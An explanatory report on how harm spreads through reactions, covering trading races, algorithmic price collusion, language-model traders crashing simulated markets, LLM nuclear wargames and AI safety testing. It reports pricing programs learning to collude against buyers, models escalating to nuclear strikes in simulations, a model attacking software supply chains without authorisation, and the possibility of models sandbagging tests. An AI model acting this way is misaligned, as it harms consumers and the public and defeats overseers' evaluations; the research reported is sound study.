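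The average race was worth only about £2. Dividing all race profits by the volume traded outside races gives a cost of 0.53 basis points, or about 50p on a £10,000 trade. The spread investors paid averaged just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would lower the cost of trading by 17%. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share trading worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

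A faster trader who accepts an outdated offer directly harms the trader who made it. Other investors are harmed through reaction, because the traders who make these offers expect such losses and widen their spreads to cover them. Aquilina and colleagues observed the losses but calculated the effect on spreads using a model in which competition passes the costs on. The 17% figure is therefore a prediction about a market with different rules, such as one where exchanges collect orders for a short interval and match them together, so that being a microsecond faster no longer helps.

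The Canadian results fit this account. Market makers who had to pay for each message updated their offers less often, leaving more offers out of date, and spreads widened. A fee on messages can therefore make the problem worse, even though it seems aimed at the same kind of high-speed trading.

### Two petrol stations with pricing software

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Nobody published a list of the stations that bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations used it from their prices. They looked for sudden, lasting changes in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its price. Most of these changes occurred around 2017, which suggests that the method mostly detects stations adopting the software.

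Simply comparing stations with and without the software could be misleading, because an owner might buy it when local competition was already changing. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A decision made for a whole brand is less likely to depend on conditions in one town.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. They then looked at places with exactly two stations:

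| Stations with the software | Change in the market's average margin |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | +28% |

Margins rose only when both competing stations had the software, which suggests that the programs were responding to each other. If the software worked mainly by predicting demand or cutting waste, margins should also have risen at stations with no competitor and at stations whose rival still set prices by hand. A station can keep its price high only if its rival doesn't undercut it, and the rival has little reason to do so if the station's program quickly detects and matches every price cut.

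The whole increase in what drivers pay for petrol comes from the interaction between the two stations' software, so removing the software from either station would remove the increase. A regulator who examined only one station's program, or tested it against a human competitor, might find no harm.

These reactions can make the method misidentify adopters. A manager without the software might start changing prices more often because the station across the road had it, and the method could then count both stations as adopters. A brand's headquarters might also have made other changes when it bought the software. Neither problem obviously explains why the increase appears only when both stations adopt, but the exact 28% figure is less certain than that pattern.

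### How learning programs keep prices high

Simulations can show how two pricing programs might reach high prices without anyone telling them to. In Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the sellers use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation. In the basic version, the situation is the pair of prices that both sellers charged last time. After each round, the program updates the score of the price it chose:

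new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. With 15 possible prices and two sellers, there are 225 situations, so each program has 3,375 scores to learn. The prices run from 1.43 to 1.97. The competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

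At first, each program often picks prices at random. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a program can't learn to collude at this stage because a rival choosing at random doesn't punish a price cut. As random choices become rarer, each seller's next price starts to depend on what the other just did. If price cuts tend to lead to several rounds of low prices, the programs give them lower scores and stop making them.

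In an invented example, a seller earns an extra 10 by cutting its price once, but its rival's response then costs it 4 in each of the next four rounds. If each round counts 95% as much as the one before, the future loss is worth about 14.1, so the cut doesn't pay. Calvano et al. found that pricing programs consistently settled above the competitive price, and that a price cut was followed by a limited period of punishment and then a gradual return to high prices. Buyers pay more because each program has learned how the other will react.

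*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) simulates sellers that change their prices at random times. Collusion was more likely when a seller's program could detect a rival's current price and respond to it. Random timing made it harder for simpler programs that didn't remember past prices to settle on high prices together.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found something similar in a simulated financial market. The traders are learning programs with private information about an asset's value. If they all trade heavily on it, the price quickly moves to the true value and their profits shrink. The programs learned to trade less heavily, which made prices less accurate and kept their profits above the competitive level at the expense of those trading against them.

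The restraint came about in two ways. In one, a suspicious price move triggers a period of heavy trading that punishes everyone, much as in the simulated price wars. Fair Observer, a news site, summarises the other as "homogenized learning biases", meaning that the programs share the same learning errors. For example, a program might trade heavily, lose money through bad luck and avoid heavy trading from then on, so the error is never corrected. If every program learns this way, they all become too cautious without any punishment.

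Only the first of these mechanisms involves harm through other programs' reactions to a particular trade. A researcher can distinguish the mechanisms in a simulation by forcing one program to trade heavily and watching whether the others respond. High profits or petrol margins alone don't show which mechanism produced them.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues say is absent. This is a reasonable objection to the word, but it doesn't change how much the other traders lose.

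### Long training, few rivals and simple markets

The most common objection to these simulations is that the programs take too long to learn. Q-learning typically needs hundreds of thousands of rounds, which could mean decades in a real market. Calvano and his co-authors reply that Q-learning is slow by design. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* supports their reply by showing that more advanced programs learned to collude much faster in some runs of the same simulated market.

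A company could also train its program against a copy of itself before using it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) defends this approach, arguing that it usually produces strategies that work well against many opponents. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports a test in which it didn't. Programs that had learned together scored 0.669 on an index of collusion. The score fell to 0.134 when each was paired with a program from a separate training run and neither could keep learning.

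So the programs had mostly learned strategies that worked with one particular partner. This weakens the reply about training in advance, because two competing companies would normally train their programs separately. It doesn't refute that reply, because Calvano and his co-authors found that programs with new partners returned to high prices if they could keep learning, though only after tens of thousands more rounds. A strategy can also be simple enough to work with new partners, such as charging the monopoly price whenever both sellers did so in the previous round.

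Another objection is that most of the simulations have only two sellers. The number of situations a Q-learning program has to handle is P^(N×H), where P is the number of possible prices, N the number of sellers and H the number of past rounds it keeps in memory. With 20 prices, five sellers and three rounds, this is about 33 quintillion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) concludes that storing every score in a table becomes impractical even in markets of moderate size. Programs that estimate scores with a neural network don't need such a table. Calvano and his co-authors found that their result held when they changed the number of sellers, but it may not hold in much larger markets.

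Simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. Calvano and his co-authors varied costs, demand and several kinds of uncertainty, and prices stayed above the competitive level. But *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), a review of this research, lists a study in which high prices broke down because the programs' early experiments favoured low ones. A simulation can therefore show that harm of this kind is possible and how it would work, but not how common it is.

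The German data are a better guide to that. They also partly answer all three objections, since real stations raised their margins within a few years. The increase was gradual, as one would expect if the programs were learning. But the researchers couldn't see the software's code, so the stations may have used something quite different from Q-learning, such as a fixed rule to match the rival's price.

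### Markets with language-model traders

Programs built on language models don't have to learn a market from nothing, so the objection about training time mostly doesn't apply to them. They can also read the news, so they could react to false reports like those that moved share prices in 2013 and 2023.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tests this by comparing a simulated stock market with and without language-model traders. Without them, a fake headline barely moved prices. With 100 of them, it rarely caused a crash, but with 300, every run crashed, whichever of three models the traders used. Together, these traders held only a quarter to three-quarters as many shares as a selling program that the market could absorb, so their simultaneous selling seems to have done more damage than the amount they sold would suggest.

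The results depended heavily on the model and the headline. After the false White House tweet of 2013, 300 simulated traders using DeepSeek or Gemini crashed the market in every run. Those using a model called Luna held their shares, so the tweet had no effect. After an older false press release about the company Emulex, 200 traders using any of the three models caused a crash in 92% of runs.

The traders could also make crashes more likely without any false news. Gemini's traders bought some shares when prices fell, yet a shock that the market would have absorbed without them led to a crash in 58% of runs with 600 of them and 92% with 800. Luna's traders didn't trade on price changes alone, and crashes were no more common with them than without them.

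Similar reactions can be useful when the information is correct. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulates a market in which traders using Claude or Gemini replace traders who buy and sell at random. The larger the AI traders' share of the market, the more closely the price followed the asset's true value. Similar reactions can therefore make prices more accurate after a true report and cause a crash after a false one. A test that uses only accurate information would miss this danger.

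In the simulated auctions of *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), having sellers use different models instead of the same one did not always make collusion less likely. Sellers colluded sooner and more strongly when they were under pressure to make more profit. Sellers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised with buyers more often than those using GPT-4.1. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) also finds large differences between model families, and between market roles.

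None of these experiments shows what language models do to real markets. *Agentic Trading* (May 2026) noted a lack of studies of their combined effect at scale and suggested using simulations to generate hypotheses. If firms had to label the accounts that language models control, an exchange could test one of these hypotheses. After the next false headline, it could check whether those accounts sold together and whether prices fell further in shares where they did more of the trading.

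## Escalation in simulated crises

Until somebody fires a weapon, nearly all the harm in a crisis comes from reactions to threats and other moves. If an AI system persuades one government to mobilise its troops, for example, the rival may pull back, wait or mobilise too, and the damage depends mostly on which it does. A strike does direct harm, but the retaliation after that may do far more.

Nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so researchers can't reconstruct one from records the way investigators reconstructed the flash crash. Instead, they ask language models to play national leaders in simulated crises. The most informative games are reactive simulations, in which each side responds to what the other has done.

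### Escalation ladders

An escalation ladder is a list of the moves open to a state, ranked from the mildest to the most destructive. The strategist Herman Kahn published one with 44 rungs in 1965. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reduced it to 30 options and gave each a number:

| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
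| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military moves |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear signals and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Three levels of limited nuclear strike |
| 850 and 950 | Two threats of all-out nuclear attack |
| 1000 | All-out nuclear war |

The numbers rank the moves but don't measure damage. A threat to destroy cities (850) ranks above a nuclear attack on a military base (575), although the threat by itself kills nobody. The models in Payne's games received only the descriptions of the moves, not the numbers.

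In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) sorted moves into six categories. The xth category scores 2ˣ − 4 points, which gives −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attack. One nuclear attack therefore counts as much as five non-violent escalations. These weights reflect a judgement about severity, and Rivera and colleagues also give results under two other scales.

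### Eight nations run by one model

In Rivera and colleagues' game, a single language model played all eight fictional nations for 14 turns. Each turn, every nation could send messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27. Another model then summarised the consequences. Rivera and colleagues ran the game ten times for each of five models from each of three starting points: neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack.

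Every model escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 turns. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear attacks in that scenario made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, none of those of GPT-4 and Claude 2, and 7% of those of a version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual safety training.

Newer models replaced all of these long ago, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The average scores are also of little use for measuring reactions. They could rise because the nations are responding to one another, or because each becomes more aggressive as the game goes on, whatever the others do.

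Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with a small model from Mistral. When they told it to think privately about de-escalation before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, reduced the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

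But Elbaum and Panter gave the new instruction to all eight nations. Each nation was calmer and also faced seven calmer neighbours, so the 57% combines both effects. A government can change its own system's instructions but not its rival's, so giving the instruction to only one nation and observing what the other seven did would be a more relevant test.

### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn had three phases:

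1. **Reflection:** The model assesses the situation, its rival's credibility and its own abilities.
2. **Forecast:** It predicts the rival's next move and states how confident it is.
3. **Decision:** It chooses a public signal and an action, which need not match.

Both sides complete all three phases before either sees the other's choice, so neither can respond until the next turn. The side that makes the higher move gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game outright.

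In 95% of the games, at least one side made a move at 450 or above, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. That range includes the two threats of all-out attack, so the share of games with an actual strike may be slightly lower. In 76% of the games, at least one side reached 850 or above.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower move and the game's rule for random accidents raised it to 1000. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from these counts, but three cases are far too few to estimate a rate.

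### How often the rival backed down

The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 25% of the 268 moves at any nuclear level (125 or above). For moves at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in his main discussion and 14% (4 of 28) in a breakdown by model. A single case could explain the difference, since 5 of 28 is 18%. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 6% to 31%.

Press accounts describe these results differently. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gives 25% as the rate after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but that figure also covers much milder moves, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), is also slightly misleading, because at least one side signalled nuclear action in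 every game and both sides did so in 95%.

"Backing down" here means only using or threatening less force than before. No model chose any of the eight concessions, and the mildest move any model made was a return to pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. A rival that didn't back down may have stayed at the same level of escalation, so a 14% rate of backing down doesn't mean that the other 86% escalated.

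The rate also leaves out nuclear moves on the last turn of a game, because there was no next turn for a reply. Some of these moves won the game, so the figures omit the cases in which escalation worked best for the side that tried it.

### Comparing a threat with a milder move

Even a precise rate of backing down would not show what a nuclear move changed. For that, a researcher needs to know what the rival would have done after a milder move from the same position:

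Reaction effect = P(rival escalates | harsher move, position) − P(rival escalates | milder move, position)

P is a probability, and the position includes all the information the rival has when it decides, such as who holds which territory, how much time is left and how the other side has behaved so far.

Simply comparing what follows threats with what follows protests would usually exaggerate the effect, because leaders tend to make threats when a crisis is already bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of games contains 100 threats and 100 protests:

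| Position | Rival escalates after a threat | Rival escalates after a protest |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 3 of 10 (30%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Tense | 72 of 90 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| All | 75 of 100 (75%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |

In both positions, a threat raises the chance of escalation by 20 percentage points. The totals suggest 60.

This problem is easier to solve with language models than with people, because a researcher can rerun a program from the same saved position many times. The researcher could save a game in mid-crisis, insert a threat and run the rival's next turn 100 times, then do the same with a protest in place of the threat. The difference in how often the rival escalates would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points. Playing every branch to the end would show the total effect on the outcome, including the effect of later replies. Copying the rival's replies from the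 protest branch into the threat branch would help to isolate the direct effect.

A milder move isn't always safer. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and kept its promise, and its rivals learned they could escalate against it. A firmer move in those games could have had a negative reaction effect, meaning less harm from the rivals' reactions.

None of the studies described here reports this measure, but Payne's accident rule could be used to estimate something close to it. When a side chooses a nuclear-level move, the program sometimes raises it by one to three rungs. The chance of this is 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high that side rated the risk of miscalculation. The rival sees only the final move and can't tell whether it was an accident. Among sides that choose the same rung and give the same risk rating, only chance determines whose rivals face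 a harsher move, as in a randomised experiment.

Payne doesn't make this comparison, but he has published his code and results, so someone else could. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, which leaves few in each group when divided by rung and risk rating. The rule also doesn't apply to conventional moves, so it can't show the effect of switching from conventional to nuclear moves. Payne found that no model told its rival that a move had been an accident, and that models treated their rivals' accidents as deliberate.

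*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how to test models from a fixed position in a crisis. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance and asked nine models only for the tenth move, so their earlier choices could not affect the result. Changing one of the opponent's moves in those rounds could measure how the models react to it, but Touchent changed the language of the prompt instead. The crisis ended with the tenth round, so the opponent never replied to the models' moves.

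### Experts and simulated experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared 21 teams of national security experts, 107 people in all, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The human and simulated teams advised the US president in the same scripted crisis with China near Taiwan, but did not play against each other.

In the first move, a team recommended when to fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever the team said, the president then used the weapon automatically, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. In the second move, the team chose a response to China, which was randomly assigned to try either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

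Because China's conduct was chosen at random, this design does measure a reaction. The experts and both models changed their choices depending on that conduct. But the experiment shows only how US advisers respond to China, not how China would respond to them, because the teams' first recommendations had no effect on what happened next.

Expert teams that took aggressive actions in the first move had a 90% chance of doing so in the second, compared with 67% for teams that took de-escalatory actions. These figures measure how consistent each team was between moves, though they could easily be mistaken for a measure of reactions.

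Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 13 of the 21 possible actions. For GPT-4, the same was true of 8 actions. With only 21 human teams, this is fairly weak evidence that the models behaved like the experts.

The models and the experts differed most clearly over the new weapon. GPT-3.5 let it fire automatically more often than the experts did, while GPT-4 tended to let it choose targets but not fire. Overall, the models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first move, with no clear pattern in the second. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, and describing all of them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices.

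The length of the simulated discussion also affected how aggressive the models were. They became more aggressive, and closer to the experts, when they wrote out a debate between the advisers before deciding. Comparisons of human and model aggression can therefore depend on a setting that seems unrelated to the crisis. Both models are now very old, and newer ones may be much better at playing a character.

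### Do the models or the games cause the escalation?

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that treating games between language models as wargames is a category error. In their view, wargames exist to study how people make decisions under pressure, so a game without people can only provide evidence about the models. Payne, however, thinks such games could help explain real crises if researchers first checked the models against known patterns of human reasoning.

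The objection matters more when estimating how much harm an AI system's recommendation would do, because that harm depends on the rival, which will probably be a government run by people. It matters less when predicting what the system would recommend, which calls for evidence about the model.

Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Nuclear strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but much less about accepting defeat or ending a war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on adversaries believing their threats.

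League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer another explanation. They ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and let the models set their own goals. The crisis didn't lead to war, even after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They suggest the escalation came from the game's goals rather than from the models.

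League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that this can't settle the matter. Their players also described moves in their own words, while Payne's chose from a menu. They therefore propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying both the source of the goals and the format of the moves. Such an experiment should also record who escalated first and who followed, because a goal given to Red could cause harm either through Red's own attacks or through Blue's responses to pressure from Red.

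They would also extend Panda and Reddie's definition of a wargame to cover non-human decision-makers. They expect teams of people and AI systems to make more of these decisions in future, so they think wargames should study the AI systems' choices as well.

Payne's games provide some support for League and Dawson's explanation. The rules reward whichever side makes the higher move, and in one scenario the models are told that whoever strikes first will probably survive. A model that escalates in these games may therefore just be trying to win.

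But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved very differently under the same rules. In the same scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini reached 850, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going above 125. Touchent found a similar contrast in a game where launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. The game and the model both seem to matter, and League and Dawson's experiment would need several models to show how much each matters.

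### Deadlines, wording and language

GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It made a move at 450 or above in 17% of open-ended games and in all games with a deadline. Its earlier restraint may have made its later escalation more dangerous, because Gemini twice dismissed its warnings just before GPT-5.2 attacked.

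The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, including the threat of a first strike or the overthrow of the government, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadline from those of the stakes. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

Small changes in instructions can greatly change how often a model launches. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to write the analysis in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

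*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 written scenarios, half of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about national survival and nuclear options raised the rate by up to 8 percentage points. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. A measure of reactions based on one run per move would therefore be mostly noise.

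In Jensen and colleagues' study, every model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, whereas 95% of Payne's games included it. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts answers and the second counts games. Payne's two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of a strike, nearly half the games would include at least one. The higher stakes, scoring rules and rivals' moves in Payne's games could explain much of the rest. Jensen and colleagues asked separate questions with no rival to respond, so their figures leave out any escalation that builds up through replies.

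### When people have to answer a machine

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The effects of an AI system's advice would then depend on how at least two groups of people respond, the leaders it advises and the leaders of the rival state, but games between models include neither group.

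People may also react differently to a move if they think a machine made it. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back* (2026) reports an experiment on competitive bidding with 1,395 participants. Each participant faced another person, an AI system trained to imitate human bidding, or an AI system trained to play as well as possible against people. The researchers varied what participants were told about their opponent independently of whom they faced, to distinguish the effect of the label from the effect of the opponent's behaviour. People escalated against an opponent labelled human and held back against one labelled an optimising machine.

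The effect seen in a bidding contest could be quite different in a nuclear crisis, when a government's survival is at stake. Payne cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A more credible threat might lead a rival to give way or to strike first.

Researchers could test this by giving experts a crisis in progress, randomly choosing whether the other side has just made a threat or a milder move, and randomly telling them that a person or an AI system recommended it. Experts are hard to recruit, and they can't replay a situation without remembering it. Researchers would therefore probably do best to use language models to find the few situations where the choice of move seems to matter most, and save the experts for those.

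## Safety tests of general-purpose AI models

Companies and governments test general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for many dangers besides escalation in a crisis. The best-known tests check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Most tests record only what the model does. But dangerous advice causes injury only if someone acts on it, and people may try to stop an intruder in a real network. Tests that leave these people out can provide little evidence of how much harm would follow.

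### Five kinds of test

The table ranks tests roughly by how much reaction they contain.

| Kind of test | Who reacts to the model | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Nobody | Every reaction |
| Simulated user | A program playing a person | Real people's mistakes, feelings and actions |
| Real people | Volunteers | Anyone the volunteers would affect or depend on |
| Other AI agents | Programs, often over many rounds | People |
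| Monitoring after release | Users in daily life | A comparison group, and usually anyone outside the conversation |

The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions written by experts, is an example of the first kind. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Fixed questions are cheap and easy to repeat, but they can't show what a beginner would do with the answers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that a model may hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on a public test.

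In other tests, a second program plays the user. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) used simulated conversations to measure how often models talk as if they had feelings or a relationship with the user. This behaviour was more common in later replies, so a test of single answers would mostly have missed it. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, recommend simulated users for situations that would be unethical to test on real people, such as a conversation with someone in a mental health crisis. They warn that these simulations can portray minority groups inaccurately and make their members seem too alike.

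A test can also simulate the model's surroundings. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. This result is evidence of what the model would do, but not of how quickly anyone would notice such attacks.

Tests with other AI agents include the crisis games and simulated auctions described earlier. *Colosseum* (2026) audits collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate. These tests can include far more reactions than a trial with volunteers because programs can respond to one another hundreds of times. However, people might respond differently than programs do.

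After a model's release, developers can study how people use it. Phang and colleagues (2025) combined an analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of users, and found that very heavy users tended to report more signs of dependence. People who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that it made them dependent. Chat logs also usually end with the conversation, so if a user follows bad advice and hurts somebody else, the injury probably won't appear in the logs.

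### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Hong and colleagues ran the largest published trial of whether AI models help beginners do hazardous biology. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that represent parts of the process of making a virus.

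The participants are the responders. A chatbot can't handle laboratory equipment, so all of its effect comes from what people do with its advice. The internet-only group shows what people would do without the chatbot, a comparison that a fixed set of questions doesn't provide.

Four people with access to the models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. Excluding people who dropped out can bias a randomised trial, but 64 people remained in each group, so there is no obvious sign that the models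 affected who stayed.

When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a slight hindrance or a substantial benefit.

The results were much less dramatic than the models' benchmark scores might suggest. One likely reason is that a beginner may not recognize a wrong answer, while an expert can spot it and ask a better question. The models often gave wrong details for one of the tasks, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, participants with the models came to think them less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

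A fixed test would therefore have overstated the danger from these models when used by these people. It might understate the danger from a skilled user, who could get more out of a model than its answers to standard questions suggest. Hong and colleagues also think their trial may underestimate what more practised beginners could achieve.

Trials like this are expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or more than 22,000 hours of paid laboratory time in total. Even so, the trial was too small for its main question, because far fewer people succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the internet-only group's actual success rate, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

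The results also went out of date quickly. Participants used models from summer 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026. Much more capable models have come out since, so the trial provides little evidence of how much a beginner could do with a current model.

Even this trial left out most of the other people who would matter in a real attempt. Participants didn't have to buy materials, so the trial didn't include suppliers, who could refuse an order or report it and would probably make the attempt harder. The researchers had also blocked email and messaging, so participants couldn't ask for help from a knowledgeable friend, who would make it easier.

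### A network with nobody defending it

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the institute's hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

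| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models worked without human help, their safeguards against hacking were switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

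The test is strong evidence of what the models can do, but it can't show how often they would succeed against a company whose staff were looking for intruders. The AI Security Institute had acknowledged this limit in its earlier tests, which had no active defenders and didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. According to The Decoder, the institute was already building harder tests with active defences.

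Adding one team of defenders would not be enough, because defenders differ so much. In 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published the results of simulated attacks in which human testers used the same approach at the same time on two organisations that run critical infrastructure. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation disconnected the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. The testers still reached the most sensitive systems at both, so fast reactions didn't guarantee safety. Geller's *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (2026) reports that CISA's explanations for why organisations fail to stop attacks include poor coordination between departments and blind spots in cloud services.

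GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 40 times as long as the slowest of those disconnections, so alert defenders would have had plenty of time to act. But a model might behave differently if it expected defenders, for example by moving more cautiously. Testers therefore can't estimate how it would do against a good team by subtracting the attacks that team would have noticed from the undefended result.

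Defenders can also make the outcome worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful break-in costs a company $1 million and that defenders stop 70% of break-ins by shutting down the network. If each shutdown costs $200,000, the average loss per attack falls from $1 million to $440,000. If the model does the same thing to a hospital or a factory that can't work offline, and each shutdown costs $2 million, the average loss rises to $1.7 million.

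### The outages of November 2026

Defenders also react to warnings of possible attacks. AI tools have been finding many flaws in widely used software, and organisations have hurried to patch them before hackers exploit them. A rushed patch can break something. Former security officials have warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

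Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. The aviation fault led to the longest nationwide halt to US flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the official explanations. Microsoft blamed a failure during a server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix, and said that AI was not the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

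The NSA outage has the clearest connection to AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and security experts urgently called for updates. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not come back up after the patching that followed, including at the NSA. The agency said that an internal network went offline during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true if the maintenance included the patch.

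If Clayton is right, the outage was harm caused by the reaction to the flaw, since finding it broke nothing by itself. Kuo (2026) argues in *Patch Me If You Can* for a wider connection between that week's failures, but the official explanations give this only limited support. Microsoft had begun installing its network fix over the summer, well before the PHP warning, although it didn't say what the fix was for.

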